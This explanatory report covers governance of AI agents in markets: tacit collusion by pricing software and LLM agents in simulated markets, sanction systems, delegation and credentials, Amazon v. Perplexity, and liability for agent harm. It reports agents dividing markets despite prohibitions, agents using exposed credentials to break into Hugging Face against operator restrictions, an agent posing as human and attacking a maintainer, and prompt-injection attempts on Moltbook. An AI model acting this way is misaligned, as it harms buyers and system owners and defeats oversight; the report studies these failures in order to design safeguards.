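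German petrol stations provide the best evidence from a real market. Software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available there around 2017. The economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. In the version of their study circulated in 2020, where two stations competed, margins rose by about 28% if both seemed to have adopted the software but did not rise if only one had. The increase took about a year to appear, which fits programs that slowly learned not to undercut each other.

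The study infers who used the software and cannot show what the programs had learned. Even so, it supports the argument from interaction better than GovSim does, because looking only at stations where one of the two competitors used the software would have revealed nothing wrong.

### Fines and detection

A penalty can remove the reason to collude. In the grease market, each seller gains 112.5 euros a week from collusion, so an expected penalty above 112.5 euros makes competing the better choice. If the marketplace catches one case in four, the fine must exceed 450 euros.

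False alarms raise the fine needed to deter collusion. If the marketplace also wrongly fines honest sellers one week in ten, colluding raises the chance of a fine by only 15 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 750 euros. Honest sellers would pay it about five times a year.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. The formula works for an agent that cares only about profit, so nobody has to teach it that collusion is wrong.

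They tested this on a simulated market with two firms and two products. An agent ran each firm and was told to maximise long-run profit. It could see past prices and outputs and keep notes, but could not message its rival. The researchers looked for market division, a form of collusion in which each firm makes mostly one product and leaves the other to its competitor. In an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had divided a similar market in all ten runs that used one particular set of costs.

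The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, there were no rules against collusion. In the second, every agent's prompt contained a written prohibition, which explicitly named market division and warned of possible monitoring. In the third, a system of sanctions worked as follows:

1. A public file sets out the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them and the consequences of each move. The researchers call this map of states and moves a governance graph.
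2. After each round, a program checks the public market figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. If it finds enough evidence, it opens a case.
3. A second program moves the firm from good standing to a warning, then to fines and, as a last resort, to suspension. It can only make moves that the file permits.
4. The program records each move in a log that nobody can edit afterwards, and the agents read about their status in the next round.
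5. A firm that stops dividing the market can work its way back to good standing.

Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200.

### What the simulated markets showed

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model competed against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, which gave six pairings and 90 runs per condition. The researchers scored collusion from 0, meaning no evidence, to 4, meaning severe:

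| | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Firms' total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules, a large effect, and did so in all six pairings. The written prohibition made little difference overall, reducing Grok-4 Fast's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. Pairing different developers' models did not reliably prevent collusion, so a market with a mix of models may be no safer from it.

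The result is impressive but narrower than it looks. The researchers scored collusion using largely the same measures that triggered the fines, and the notices told agents to diversify their production. An agent could therefore lower its score by making more of both products, whether or not buyers were better off. Firms' profits fell by about 16%, but the fines themselves account for some of that drop. The sanctioned agents also received fresh advice each round, while the agents under the written prohibition got the same text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the fines from the effect of better instructions.

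The sanctions also needed a lot of enforcement, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over 90 runs, even though the market was very easy to supervise. It had two firms, complete public data and a supervisor that knew what competition would look like. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just under fixed thresholds, and want to test larger markets in which firms can communicate.

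Their conclusion that written prohibitions do not bind agents under pressure is too general. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports 5,280 simulated episodes in which rules in the prompt reduced violations to zero. A technical guard that tracked where permissions came from did equally well, while a simpler guard that checked only locally let 22 violations through. AISI also prevented nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks by stating the scope more clearly. A ban on a clearly defined act, such as using the internet, is probably easier to follow than a ban on market division, which requires the agent to judge how much of one product is too much.

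The relevant evidence for the argument from interaction is the condition with no rules, where the agents did exactly what their principals asked and still reached severe collusion in half the runs. An agent that divides the market after its prompt has forbidden this is not following its instructions, so its behaviour does not show that well-behaved agents can collude.

### Prompts, better models and training

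Sceptics can fairly reply that researchers get whatever behaviour their prompts invite. Rehm has the most striking evidence. He had agents vote on a law that would remove one named member from the group, and varied a single sentence in the prompt. During a severe shortage, 91% of agents voted for their own removal when he reminded them of their duty to the community, but only 2.5% did when he told them to act in their own interest. In every version, agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots, so a tester would have learned little about how a model would vote by asking about its values.

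So the percentages from these simulations are poor predictions of how agents will behave in real markets. But companies that deploy agents also write prompts, and "maximise long-run profit" is an ordinary goal for a company. No company controls its competitors' prompts. Groups of GPT-4o agents did noticeably worse after one greedy newcomer joined, even though the other four agents' instructions had not changed.

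Later models may cooperate better, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, lasted significantly longer than the other models in the simulation with altruistic and selfish agents. However, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models trained for reasoning contributed less to the common good and avoided paying to punish others who did the same. Neither GovSim nor the market study used the most capable models of late 2026.

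More capable models should be better at working out how much each can fish from a shared lake without depleting it. The same skill may be harmful when models set prices, because sellers that cooperate on prices are colluding. Training models to cooperate more is therefore not enough, since they would also need to recognise when cooperation harms others.

Developers could train models to give weight to people outside the deal. In the grease market, a small weight would be enough. Competing costs a seller 112.5 euros and gains the buyers 787.5, so an agent would prefer the competitive outcome if it valued a euro for the buyers at more than about 14 cents for its own company. Developers could also put several agents in a simulated market and train them on the results. This would address much of the objection to testing agents one at a time, though a developer still couldn't be sure how its model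 would behave alongside a competitor's.

Training of this kind works best when an agent can see how its own actions contribute to the harm. An agent that can see how many fish are left can work out a fair share. A selling agent has less information and usually has to guess its rival's costs to tell a collusive price from a competitive one. A purchasing agent that reads about a factory closure cannot know that 199 others have just placed the same order.

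### Whether an agent that colludes is well behaved

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical companion to the market study, argues that collusion can arise because agents successfully pursue their assigned goals, even if none of them is misaligned. One objection is that an agent that overcharges thousands of buyers has behaved badly, and its developer should have trained it not to.

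Open price-fixing is the easy case. A company that tells its agent to agree prices with a rival is giving an instruction that is illegal in most countries, and a well-behaved agent should refuse. An agent that proposes such an agreement without being told to is also at fault.

Tacit collusion is a harder case. Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally prohibits agreements between sellers, but a seller may consider its rival's likely reaction when setting a price. A human sales manager who noticed that price cuts only provoked more price cuts, and stopped making them, would usually have broken no law and might be rewarded by their employer. An agent that reaches the same conclusion has followed a legitimate instruction. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying that the agents intend anything. In this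 sense, two agents can collude even if neither has done anything its principal would want to correct.

If we called any agent that contributes to a harm badly behaved, well-behaved agents would always be safe together, but only by definition. This stricter standard would also be hard to act on. Each bicycle maker's agent would count as badly behaved for ordering 1,000 extra sets of brakes, and its developer could do little about it beforehand.

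It seems more useful to hold agents to a moderate standard, under which they avoid harm to outsiders that they can recognise and could prevent without unreasonable loss to their principals. Developers should train for this, and it would probably prevent some overuse and the more blatant kinds of collusion. But they have limited reason to take this training far. A company whose agent competes earns 900 euros a week in the grease market instead of the 1,012.5 it could earn by colluding, and it can buy its next agent from a less scrupulous developer. If one case in four is caught, an enforced fine above 450 euros would remove the advantage of colluding, whichever model the company used.

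## Identity and authority when an agent acts in another organisation

A marketplace can fine a colluding seller only if it knows whose agent set the price. Sellers also need to identify agents in an ordinary sale. When the purchasing agent tells the Japanese manufacturer that it accepts 58,000 euros for the brakes, the manufacturer needs to know which agent this is, for whom it acts, and whether it is authorised to agree to this purchase.

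### Why one answer does not settle the others

A human buyer writing from a company email address usually answers all of these questions well enough at once. An agent may answer only one of them:

- The manufacturer recognises the agent, which placed a genuine order last month. But a software vendor runs the same agent for forty companies, and the manufacturer can't tell which of them is buying today.
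- The manufacturer knows that the message comes from the bicycle maker. But the sender might be the agent that answers customers' emails, which has no authority to buy anything.
- The message contains a code that the bicycle maker issued for purchases of up to 60,000 euros. But anyone who has copied the code could have sent it.

Authentication checks identity, and authorisation checks permission. Confusing the two can cause harm. The exposed Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents used in May 2026 were genuine, so they showed that the holder had access, but not that the holder was the user they were issued to.

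An agent acting in another organisation's system needs permission from both its principal and the system's owner. If OpenAI's agent had identified itself and its operator to the Medicare statistics portal, it would still have had no right to break in.

### How authority passes along a chain

Delegation means passing limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another. In the brake order it could work like this:

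1. The bicycle maker signs a digital statement that its purchasing agent may order brakes and transport, for at most 60,000 euros in total, until 31 March.
2. The purchasing agent signs a narrower statement that lets a freight agent book transport for up to 2,000 euros. It can't let the freight agent spend 70,000 euros or book anything in April, because it has no such authority itself.
3. The shipping company checks both signatures and both expiry dates, and confirms that the freight agent's authority fits within the purchasing agent's. It then applies its own rules on what outside agents may do.
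4. The bicycle maker can withdraw the purchasing agent's authority at any time. The freight agent's authority should then lapse too, provided that the shipping company finds out.

Checking each link separately isn't enough when agents share a budget. If the purchasing agent gives three other agents 30,000 euros each, every grant is below the 60,000-euro limit, but together they could spend 90,000. Someone has to keep a running total, which is easy for a bank but much harder for three sellers who don't know about each other.

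A valid delegation chain can also carry a distorted request. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without much thought. An AI model's zone is wide because it complies with most requests that don't trigger its safety rules. In a long chain, each agent may therefore pass on a small misunderstanding without questioning it.

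Suppose the bicycle maker asks for brakes that are legal in Germany. The purchasing agent asks a search agent for "suitable brakes under 30 euros", and the search agent asks a supplier's agent for its cheapest set. Every agent has stayed within its authority, but the most important condition, that the brakes be legal in Germany, has been lost. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise such ambiguity and either challenge the request or ask a person. That would probably help, although AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that agents also need to learn to wait for the answer before acting.

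### A spending limit that changes during a negotiation

Authority can change while an agent is using it. Reid and colleagues use the term "unsanctioned transaction" for a deal that an agent makes with another organisation without its principal's authorisation. In the Gradient Institute's example, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks the limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

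Suppose the agent checks the limit at 9:00, a manager cuts it at 9:20, and the agent agrees to pay $14,000 at 9:40. The fault is in the buyer's harness, even if the model bargained very well, because the harness let the agent commit the company based on a 40-minute-old check. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

The seller did nothing wrong and had no way of noticing. The buyer was negligent, because it controlled both the limit and the check and could have prevented this without the seller's help. It would be closer to a coordination failure if the buyer had shown the seller a credential for $20,000 at 9:00 and the two companies had no agreed way to cancel it. Which company bears the loss is a separate legal question.

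A fresh check at the moment of commitment would have stopped this deal. At 9:40 the harness asks the buyer's own server for the current limit, gets $10,000 and refuses to sign. This takes a fraction of a second and requires nothing from the seller. There are two details to get right:

- The check should reserve the money. If the agent is also negotiating with another supplier and each deal costs $8,000, both deals pass a simple check against $10,000, but together they cost $16,000.
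- The harness needs a rule for when the server doesn't answer. Refusing to sign may lose a good deal, while going ahead brings back the original problem.

The alternative, which Reid and colleagues suggest for high-value commitments, is a cooling-off period in which either side can cancel. If the buyer has a day to cancel, the manager can see the $14,000 order in the afternoon and reverse it. A cooling-off period also gives people time to catch mistakes that no check of the limit would find, such as brakes that don't fit or a mistyped limit.

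However, a cooling-off period only works if a person checks the order before the period ends, and it makes the seller wait. Suppose the wait costs the seller $20 per order, and one order in 500 is unauthorised. If an unauthorised order costs $4,000 to put right, the cooling-off period saves an average of $8 per order, which is less than the wait costs. If it costs $40,000, the average saving is $80 and the wait is worthwhile. A buyer's agent could also abuse free cancellation by placing the same order with ten sellers and cancelling nine.

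The fresh check should therefore be routine, with cooling-off periods for large orders. Neither measure fully deals with irreversible actions. For example, a day to cancel doesn't help if the purchasing agent has revealed the maker's maximum price. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks, such as sending an email outside the company, need tighter limits on authority than reversible ones, such as drafting it.

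Reid and colleagues also propose that both agents state the terms in a structured form before they commit. This would reveal a disagreement over what "delivery" means, but it would catch the $14,000 deal only if someone compared the stated price with the current limit.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Only the buyer's permission was in doubt in the purchase example. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the user has given permission, but the platform objects.

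Perplexity, an American AI company, makes a web browser called Comet that includes an agent called the Assistant. A user can log in to Amazon and tell the Assistant to find and buy something. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The appeals court concluded that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" of the user and those servers (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

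In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet deliberately avoided identifying itself as an agent. It also objected that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon sued Perplexity a few days later, on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

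Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Precedent seemed to favour Amazon. According to Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had voluntarily shared their login details.

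On 9 March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

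The Ninth Circuit then overturned the injunction on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the reasoning:

1. The law applies to someone who "accesses" a computer, which the court understood as gaining entry to it.
2. The browser on the user's machine is what communicates with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers only communicate with the Assistant.
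3. The Assistant can't be the one gaining entry either, because the law is about access by a person and the Assistant is a tool, however advanced.
4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The CFAA is also a criminal law, so the court resolved doubts about its meaning against liability. It worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity access Amazon's systems.

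In ruling on a temporary order, the court found that Amazon was unlikely to win its anti-hacking claims. It expressly declined to "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" or to rule out other kinds of claim. It did not decide that users have a right to send agents wherever they have an account.

The court's reasoning also depends on where the software runs. Wilson Sonsini advise companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents use. The bicycle maker's purchasing agent probably runs on a company server and contacts the marketplace directly, so the ruling protects it much less than it protects a shopper using Comet. It seems odd that so much depends on a design choice shoppers would never notice, but the court was applying a law against computer break-ins.

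On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September and left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon relied on its terms of use when it began blocking Muse, Meta's agent, on 20 September, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied more on contract law and accused the company of misleading the appeals court.

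At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, around the start of December, the judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon continue with its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case was still open, and how each version works may matter again.

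The rule that nobody can delegate more authority than they hold helps to explain the dispute. A user's right to use an Amazon account comes from Amazon, under Amazon's conditions. If those conditions validly prohibit agents, the user has no right to send one and can't pass that right to Comet. If they don't, the user may have as much right to use an agent as to ask a friend to click the buttons. The contract claims address this question much more directly than the hacking claims did.

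Both sides have good arguments about how much power those conditions should have. Amazon can't easily tell a helpful agent from a thief with a stolen password, particularly when the agent hides what it is. Amazon told reporters that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords held in secure storage without seeing them.

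But Amazon also made a commercial complaint, that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. The Ninth Circuit was concerned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. A platform that can exclude every agent can use that power to protect itself from competition as well as to protect its customers from fraud.

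### Signed requests, credentials and payment schemes

Most technical means of identifying an agent rely on digital signatures. An agent's operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key.

A website can use the digital signature on a web request to identify who is visiting. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a general method for signing requests in 2024, and its Web Bot Auth project is adapting it to agents and other automated visitors. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and the network company Cloudflare checks such signatures for websites it protects. The signature shows that OpenAI's agent sent the request, but not which customer the agent was acting for.

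A verifiable credential is a signed statement about someone that they can show to others. A chamber of commerce might issue one confirming that the bicycle maker is a registered company. The purchasing agent could present it in Japan, and nobody there would need to call Germany to check the registration. The World Wide Web Consortium completed the current version of its standard for these credentials in 2025. Some credentials also allow selective disclosure. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent can prove that it has enough money without revealing the account balance.

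Payment schemes such as Mastercard's combine identity with a spending limit. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in 2025, builds on signed web requests. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, has the user sign "mandates" that record what the agent may buy, so the merchant can show what the user approved in a dispute.

Authenticated delegation is meant to establish, in a single exchange, who an agent is, who sent it and what it may do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems that let people sign in to one service through another or give an app access to their calendar. One digital token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do.

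| Means | What the receiver learns | What it still doesn't know | Adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed web request | Which operator's agent is visiting | For whom the agent acts and what it may do | Some large operators and web-security companies |
| Verifiable credential | What the issuer confirms about the agent or principal | Whether the issuer is reliable | Completed standard, little used by agents |
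| Agent payment scheme | That the principal approved spending within a limit | Whether the agent may do anything other than pay | On sale, but with a tiny share of purchases |
| Authenticated delegation | Who gave what authority to which agent | Whether the receiver's own rules allow the action | Common for single apps, rare for chains of agents across companies |

Payment schemes are ahead because card networks already have contracts with banks and merchants, and rules for disputed charges. But even a perfect payment credential wouldn't have settled the Amazon dispute, since Amazon's main complaint wasn't about Comet's users failing to pay.

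### Who could vouch for an agent

A credential can follow a standard without giving anyone a reason to believe it. The bicycle maker can vouch for its own agent, but this only works if the Japanese manufacturer already knows and trusts the bicycle maker. Otherwise, someone else has to vouch for the agent.

Websites have a workable system for proving identity. Companies called certificate authorities confirm that a site controls its web address, and the makers of browsers and operating systems decide which authorities to trust. An authority loses its business if they stop trusting it. In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

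Agents have no equivalent gatekeeper, and their credentials would have to cover much more than a web address. The organisations that could issue them each know only part of what the manufacturer needs:

- A developer knows which model the agent uses, but often not which company is the principal. It may know nothing about agents that run on a downloaded model.
- A bank has checked who its customer is and can confirm a payment, but it doesn't know whether the agent may sign a two-year contract.
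- A company register knows that the bicycle maker exists and who its directors are, but it has no record of its agents.
- The marketplace knows its own members, but its word may mean little elsewhere.

Sber's planned checks on GigaNetwork could work well among companies that already trust the bank. A German firm and a Japanese one would need an issuer that both accept, or two issuers that recognise each other.

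Few agents have credentials, so sellers have little reason to check them. Until more sellers do, principals have little reason to pay for them. The reporting channel has a similar problem because it works only if both firms use it. A large buyer or marketplace could start adoption by requiring credentials from a certain date, but it would probably choose an issuer that suits its own business.

### Why withdrawing a credential is difficult

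Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials quickly after it discovered the break-in because it had issued them and its own systems checked them. When many other organisations accept a credential, the issuer has to reach all of them to withdraw it. Reid and colleagues list late withdrawal as one way an agent can end up making an unsanctioned deal.

The receiver can ask the issuer before every transaction whether the credential is still valid. This gives the most current answer, but the issuer learns about each transaction, and transactions stop whenever its server is down. Browsers had the same problem with website certificates, and many accepted a certificate if the issuer didn't answer. An attacker who could block the answer could therefore keep using a cancelled certificate.

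Receivers can also download a list of cancelled credentials, but it goes out of date as soon as another credential is cancelled. Alternatively, the issuer can make credentials expire quickly and cancel one by not renewing it. If an agent places one order a minute and its credential lasts an hour, it could place up to 60 orders after its principal has withdrawn its authority. A five-minute credential would reduce this to about five, but a service with 200,000 agents would then have to issue 57.6 million credentials a day instead of 4.8 million.

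Short expiry times seem the best default for purchases, with a direct check for large ones. But a short expiry time doesn't help if the receiver checks the credential only when the agent logs in and then leaves the session open for a week. The receiver has to check the credential again when the agent does something important, just as the buyer should have checked its spending limit again at 9:40.

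Withdrawal of authority also has to reach any agents further down the chain. If the bicycle maker withdraws the purchasing agent's authority, the shipping company may still hold a valid-looking statement from the freight agent. The shipping company therefore has to check every link, including one issued by a company it has never dealt with. Withdrawal also can't cancel an order that the agent has already placed.

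### Anonymity, lock-in and agents without credentials

People can read most of the web without giving their names. If every agent had to identify its principal, a website could keep a record of who sent an agent to look up a disease or a divorce lawyer. Selective disclosure can reduce this problem by letting an agent prove that it acts for an adult, or for someone with a bank account, without naming that person. But the issuer of the credential still knows the name, and a website may be able to work it out from a delivery address.

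A better answer is to require identification only for actions that need it. A shop can let anyone compare prices anonymously, but it needs to know who is ordering on credit.

Identification makes agents easier to supervise but also easier to exclude. Constantin reports that Amazon wants agents to "operate openly" and to respect a business's decision not to deal with them. Developers therefore have a reason to hide their agents unless honest identification gets them some access in return. Walmart's plan to give each agent its own profile on the customer's account is more promising in this respect than a ban.

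A company could also become dependent on whoever issues its agents' credentials. If the marketplace accepts only credentials from one payment network or one AI developer, the bicycle maker might have to keep buying from that firm to keep its agent's access and trading history. Letting companies take their credentials to another provider would help, as would accepting several issuers. But having more issuers makes it more likely that at least one is careless enough for an attacker to exploit.

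The most obvious objection is that a dangerous agent won't register, and this is largely correct. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were getting round their operator's restrictions and would have been very unlikely to present a credential. Even an agent trained to identify itself might not do so while breaking other rules.

A receiver can infer only a little from a missing credential, since the visitor could be an attacker, a person or a harmless agent with old software. A supplier could let such visitors read its catalogue but require a credential to place an order or change an account. That would protect the supplier's business processes fairly well, but it wouldn't stop an agent that bypasses the check through a security flaw.

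### One party posing as many

One principal can run many agents, even if every agent has a valid credential. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had more than 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 agents each.

A company can run 88 agents without deceiving anyone; it might have one for each product. The problem arises when others count each agent as an independent party. If the marketplace allows each agent 100 free quotes a day, a buyer with 88 agents gets 8,800. If it ranks brakes by agents' reviews, a manufacturer with 88 agents can praise its own product 88 times. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party uses many identities to gain this kind of advantage.

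Moltbook also showed how one party can multiply its influence by repetition. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts, including 60 duplicate posts from a single actor. The platform also let people edit existing posts without logging in, so an agent could read a post from an author it trusted without knowing that someone else had changed it. A signature on each post would reveal such a change, but it wouldn't prevent the author from running many other accounts.

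False identities undermine reputation systems in particular. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent with a bad record can return under a new identity. An agent can also build trust through small, honest deals and then cheat on a large one. If cheating earns 500 euros and a new identity costs 5, a bad reputation hardly deters cheating. The marketplace could require a deposit of more than 500 euros that cheaters would forfeit, but this would also keep out small honest sellers.

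The marketplace in Singapore could apply its limits and ratings to principals instead of agents, so that 88 agents acting for one company share 100 free quotes and one reputation. To do this, it would need to know reliably whom each agent acts for, and companies can have many names too. If the bicycle maker set up ten subsidiaries, the marketplace would need to know from German company records that they all had the same owner.

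## Who answers for harm, and under whose law

Knowing which company an agent acts for does not settle who has to pay when it does damage. Suppose the purchasing agent is trying to get the brakes delivered earlier. It finds a password in an old email from the Japanese manufacturer, uses it to enter the manufacturer's production system, and deletes a week of other customers' bookings to make room. Repairing the schedule costs the manufacturer 80,000 euros.

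People use the word "responsible" for three different things here:

- *Causal attribution* establishes what happened. The bicycle maker's purchasing agent deleted the bookings.
- *Responsibility* concerns who should have acted differently. The developer trained a model that uses passwords nobody gave it, the bicycle maker didn't monitor the agent, and an employee of the manufacturer put a password in an email.
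- *Legal liability* concerns whom a court can punish or order to pay. This might be the bicycle maker alone, even if the developer deserves more of the blame.

A company can be liable without having done anything wrong, as the maker of a defective product sometimes is. Someone can also be partly responsible for harm without being liable for it, as the employee who sent the password probably is.

### Many hands

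When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others, and it may turn out that no one answers for it. This is called the problem of many hands. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AI through a literature review and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They found it within companies, where several teams share a decision, and between companies, where each can blame a supplier or a customer. Agents make the problem worse because they can start further agents, so the chain of agents may grow faster than anyone can trace it.

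The main case is an agent built on OpenClaw that proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had its own blog and social media account and passed as a human programmer. Its operator stayed unidentified for over a week, and OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, but they accept that changing the arrangement can make it possible again. For example, a code-hosting site could require an agent's operator to register before the agent can post.

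### How the trail breaks between organisations

Nobody is hiding anything in the case of the deleted bookings, but each organisation has only part of the evidence:

| Organisation | What its log contains | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | A valid login to an employee's account, then the deletions | That an AI agent used the account |
| Bicycle maker | The agent's instructions and the commands it sent | What the commands did in Japan |
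| Developer | Perhaps the model's reasoning | Whether anyone had permitted the login |

The manufacturer would probably suspect its own employee first. Even an agent with its own identity can leave a misleading record. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI* reports that Microsoft gives agents separate identities but attributes risky activity to the user when an agent acts on that user's behalf. The article also found no supplier with a complete view of an agent. In the organisations it cites, 60% of agents running on two of Anthropic's Claude products contacted at least two outside suppliers in one month.

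Companies could make their records joinable in four steps:

1. The purchasing agent attaches one reference number to every request in the deal, and every system that receives a request logs the number.
2. Each entry names the agent, its principal and the delegation the agent relied on.
3. The companies agree on what an entry contains, synchronise their clocks and keep entries for the same length of time.
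4. Each company signs its entries and includes in each one a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the entry before. If someone later alters an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches.

With the reference number in its log, the manufacturer could call the bicycle maker the same day. Hugging Face and OpenAI had no such link between their records in July 2026.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested their own program, which checks each action before an agent takes it and writes a signed, chained record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond, so delay is a poor reason for keeping bad records within one company. But the program recorded only the agent that acted, not the full chain of delegation behind it. They also leave unsolved the problem of how several companies could reach a joint finding when none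 holds the complete record.

Signed records also have limits that better engineering won't remove:

- A signature shows who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the entry was true.
- Nobody can recover what the log never captured. If it has no field for approvals, an investigator can't determine whether the agent broke a rule that required one.
- A log lists what an agent did but not what it relied on. The agent may have opened the email and still got the password from somewhere else.
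- Even a complete record doesn't determine who should have prevented the harm.

Investigators can sometimes reconstruct part of what happened without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in the text each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When they removed everything that identified the agents, its accuracy fell to 21.5% to 24.5%, far too low for a court to rely on.

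### Negligence and the defence that the AI did it

Once the manufacturer knows what happened, it needs a legal basis for its claim, and negligence is the most flexible. As Keith (2026) explains in *Panel*, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises.

The last requirement can exclude many people. English and German courts, for example, rarely compensate strangers for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. The manufacturer can cite its damaged data, but a customer whose order arrived late because its booking disappeared might get nothing.

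Defendants are also likely to argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), warned that courts might struggle with foreseeability because autonomous systems behave unpredictably. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) counter in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Their argument on this point is persuasive, although they are promoting their own system for registering agents. After the incidents of 2026, a developer can hardly claim that nobody could foresee an agent using a password it had found.

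A court may be able to find fault even when nobody can fully explain a model's decision. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior compares such cases to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the circumstances alone. This should work for the deleted bookings, but it works less well when the action looks reasonable by itself, like ordering 1,000 extra sets of brakes.

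California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm (Srinivasan, 2026). The law creates no new claim, so the manufacturer would still have to prove the rest of its case. The bicycle maker could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the manufacturer's own carelessness contributed to it.

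The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the defence of blaming the AI anyway, so AB 316 mostly saves claimants from having to argue against it. Srinivasan sees a different limit in the law's assumption of a simple chain from developer to deployer to user. If 200 purchasing agents together cause a shortage, none of their owners needs to blame the AI, because each can say that its own order did no harm.

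### Product liability

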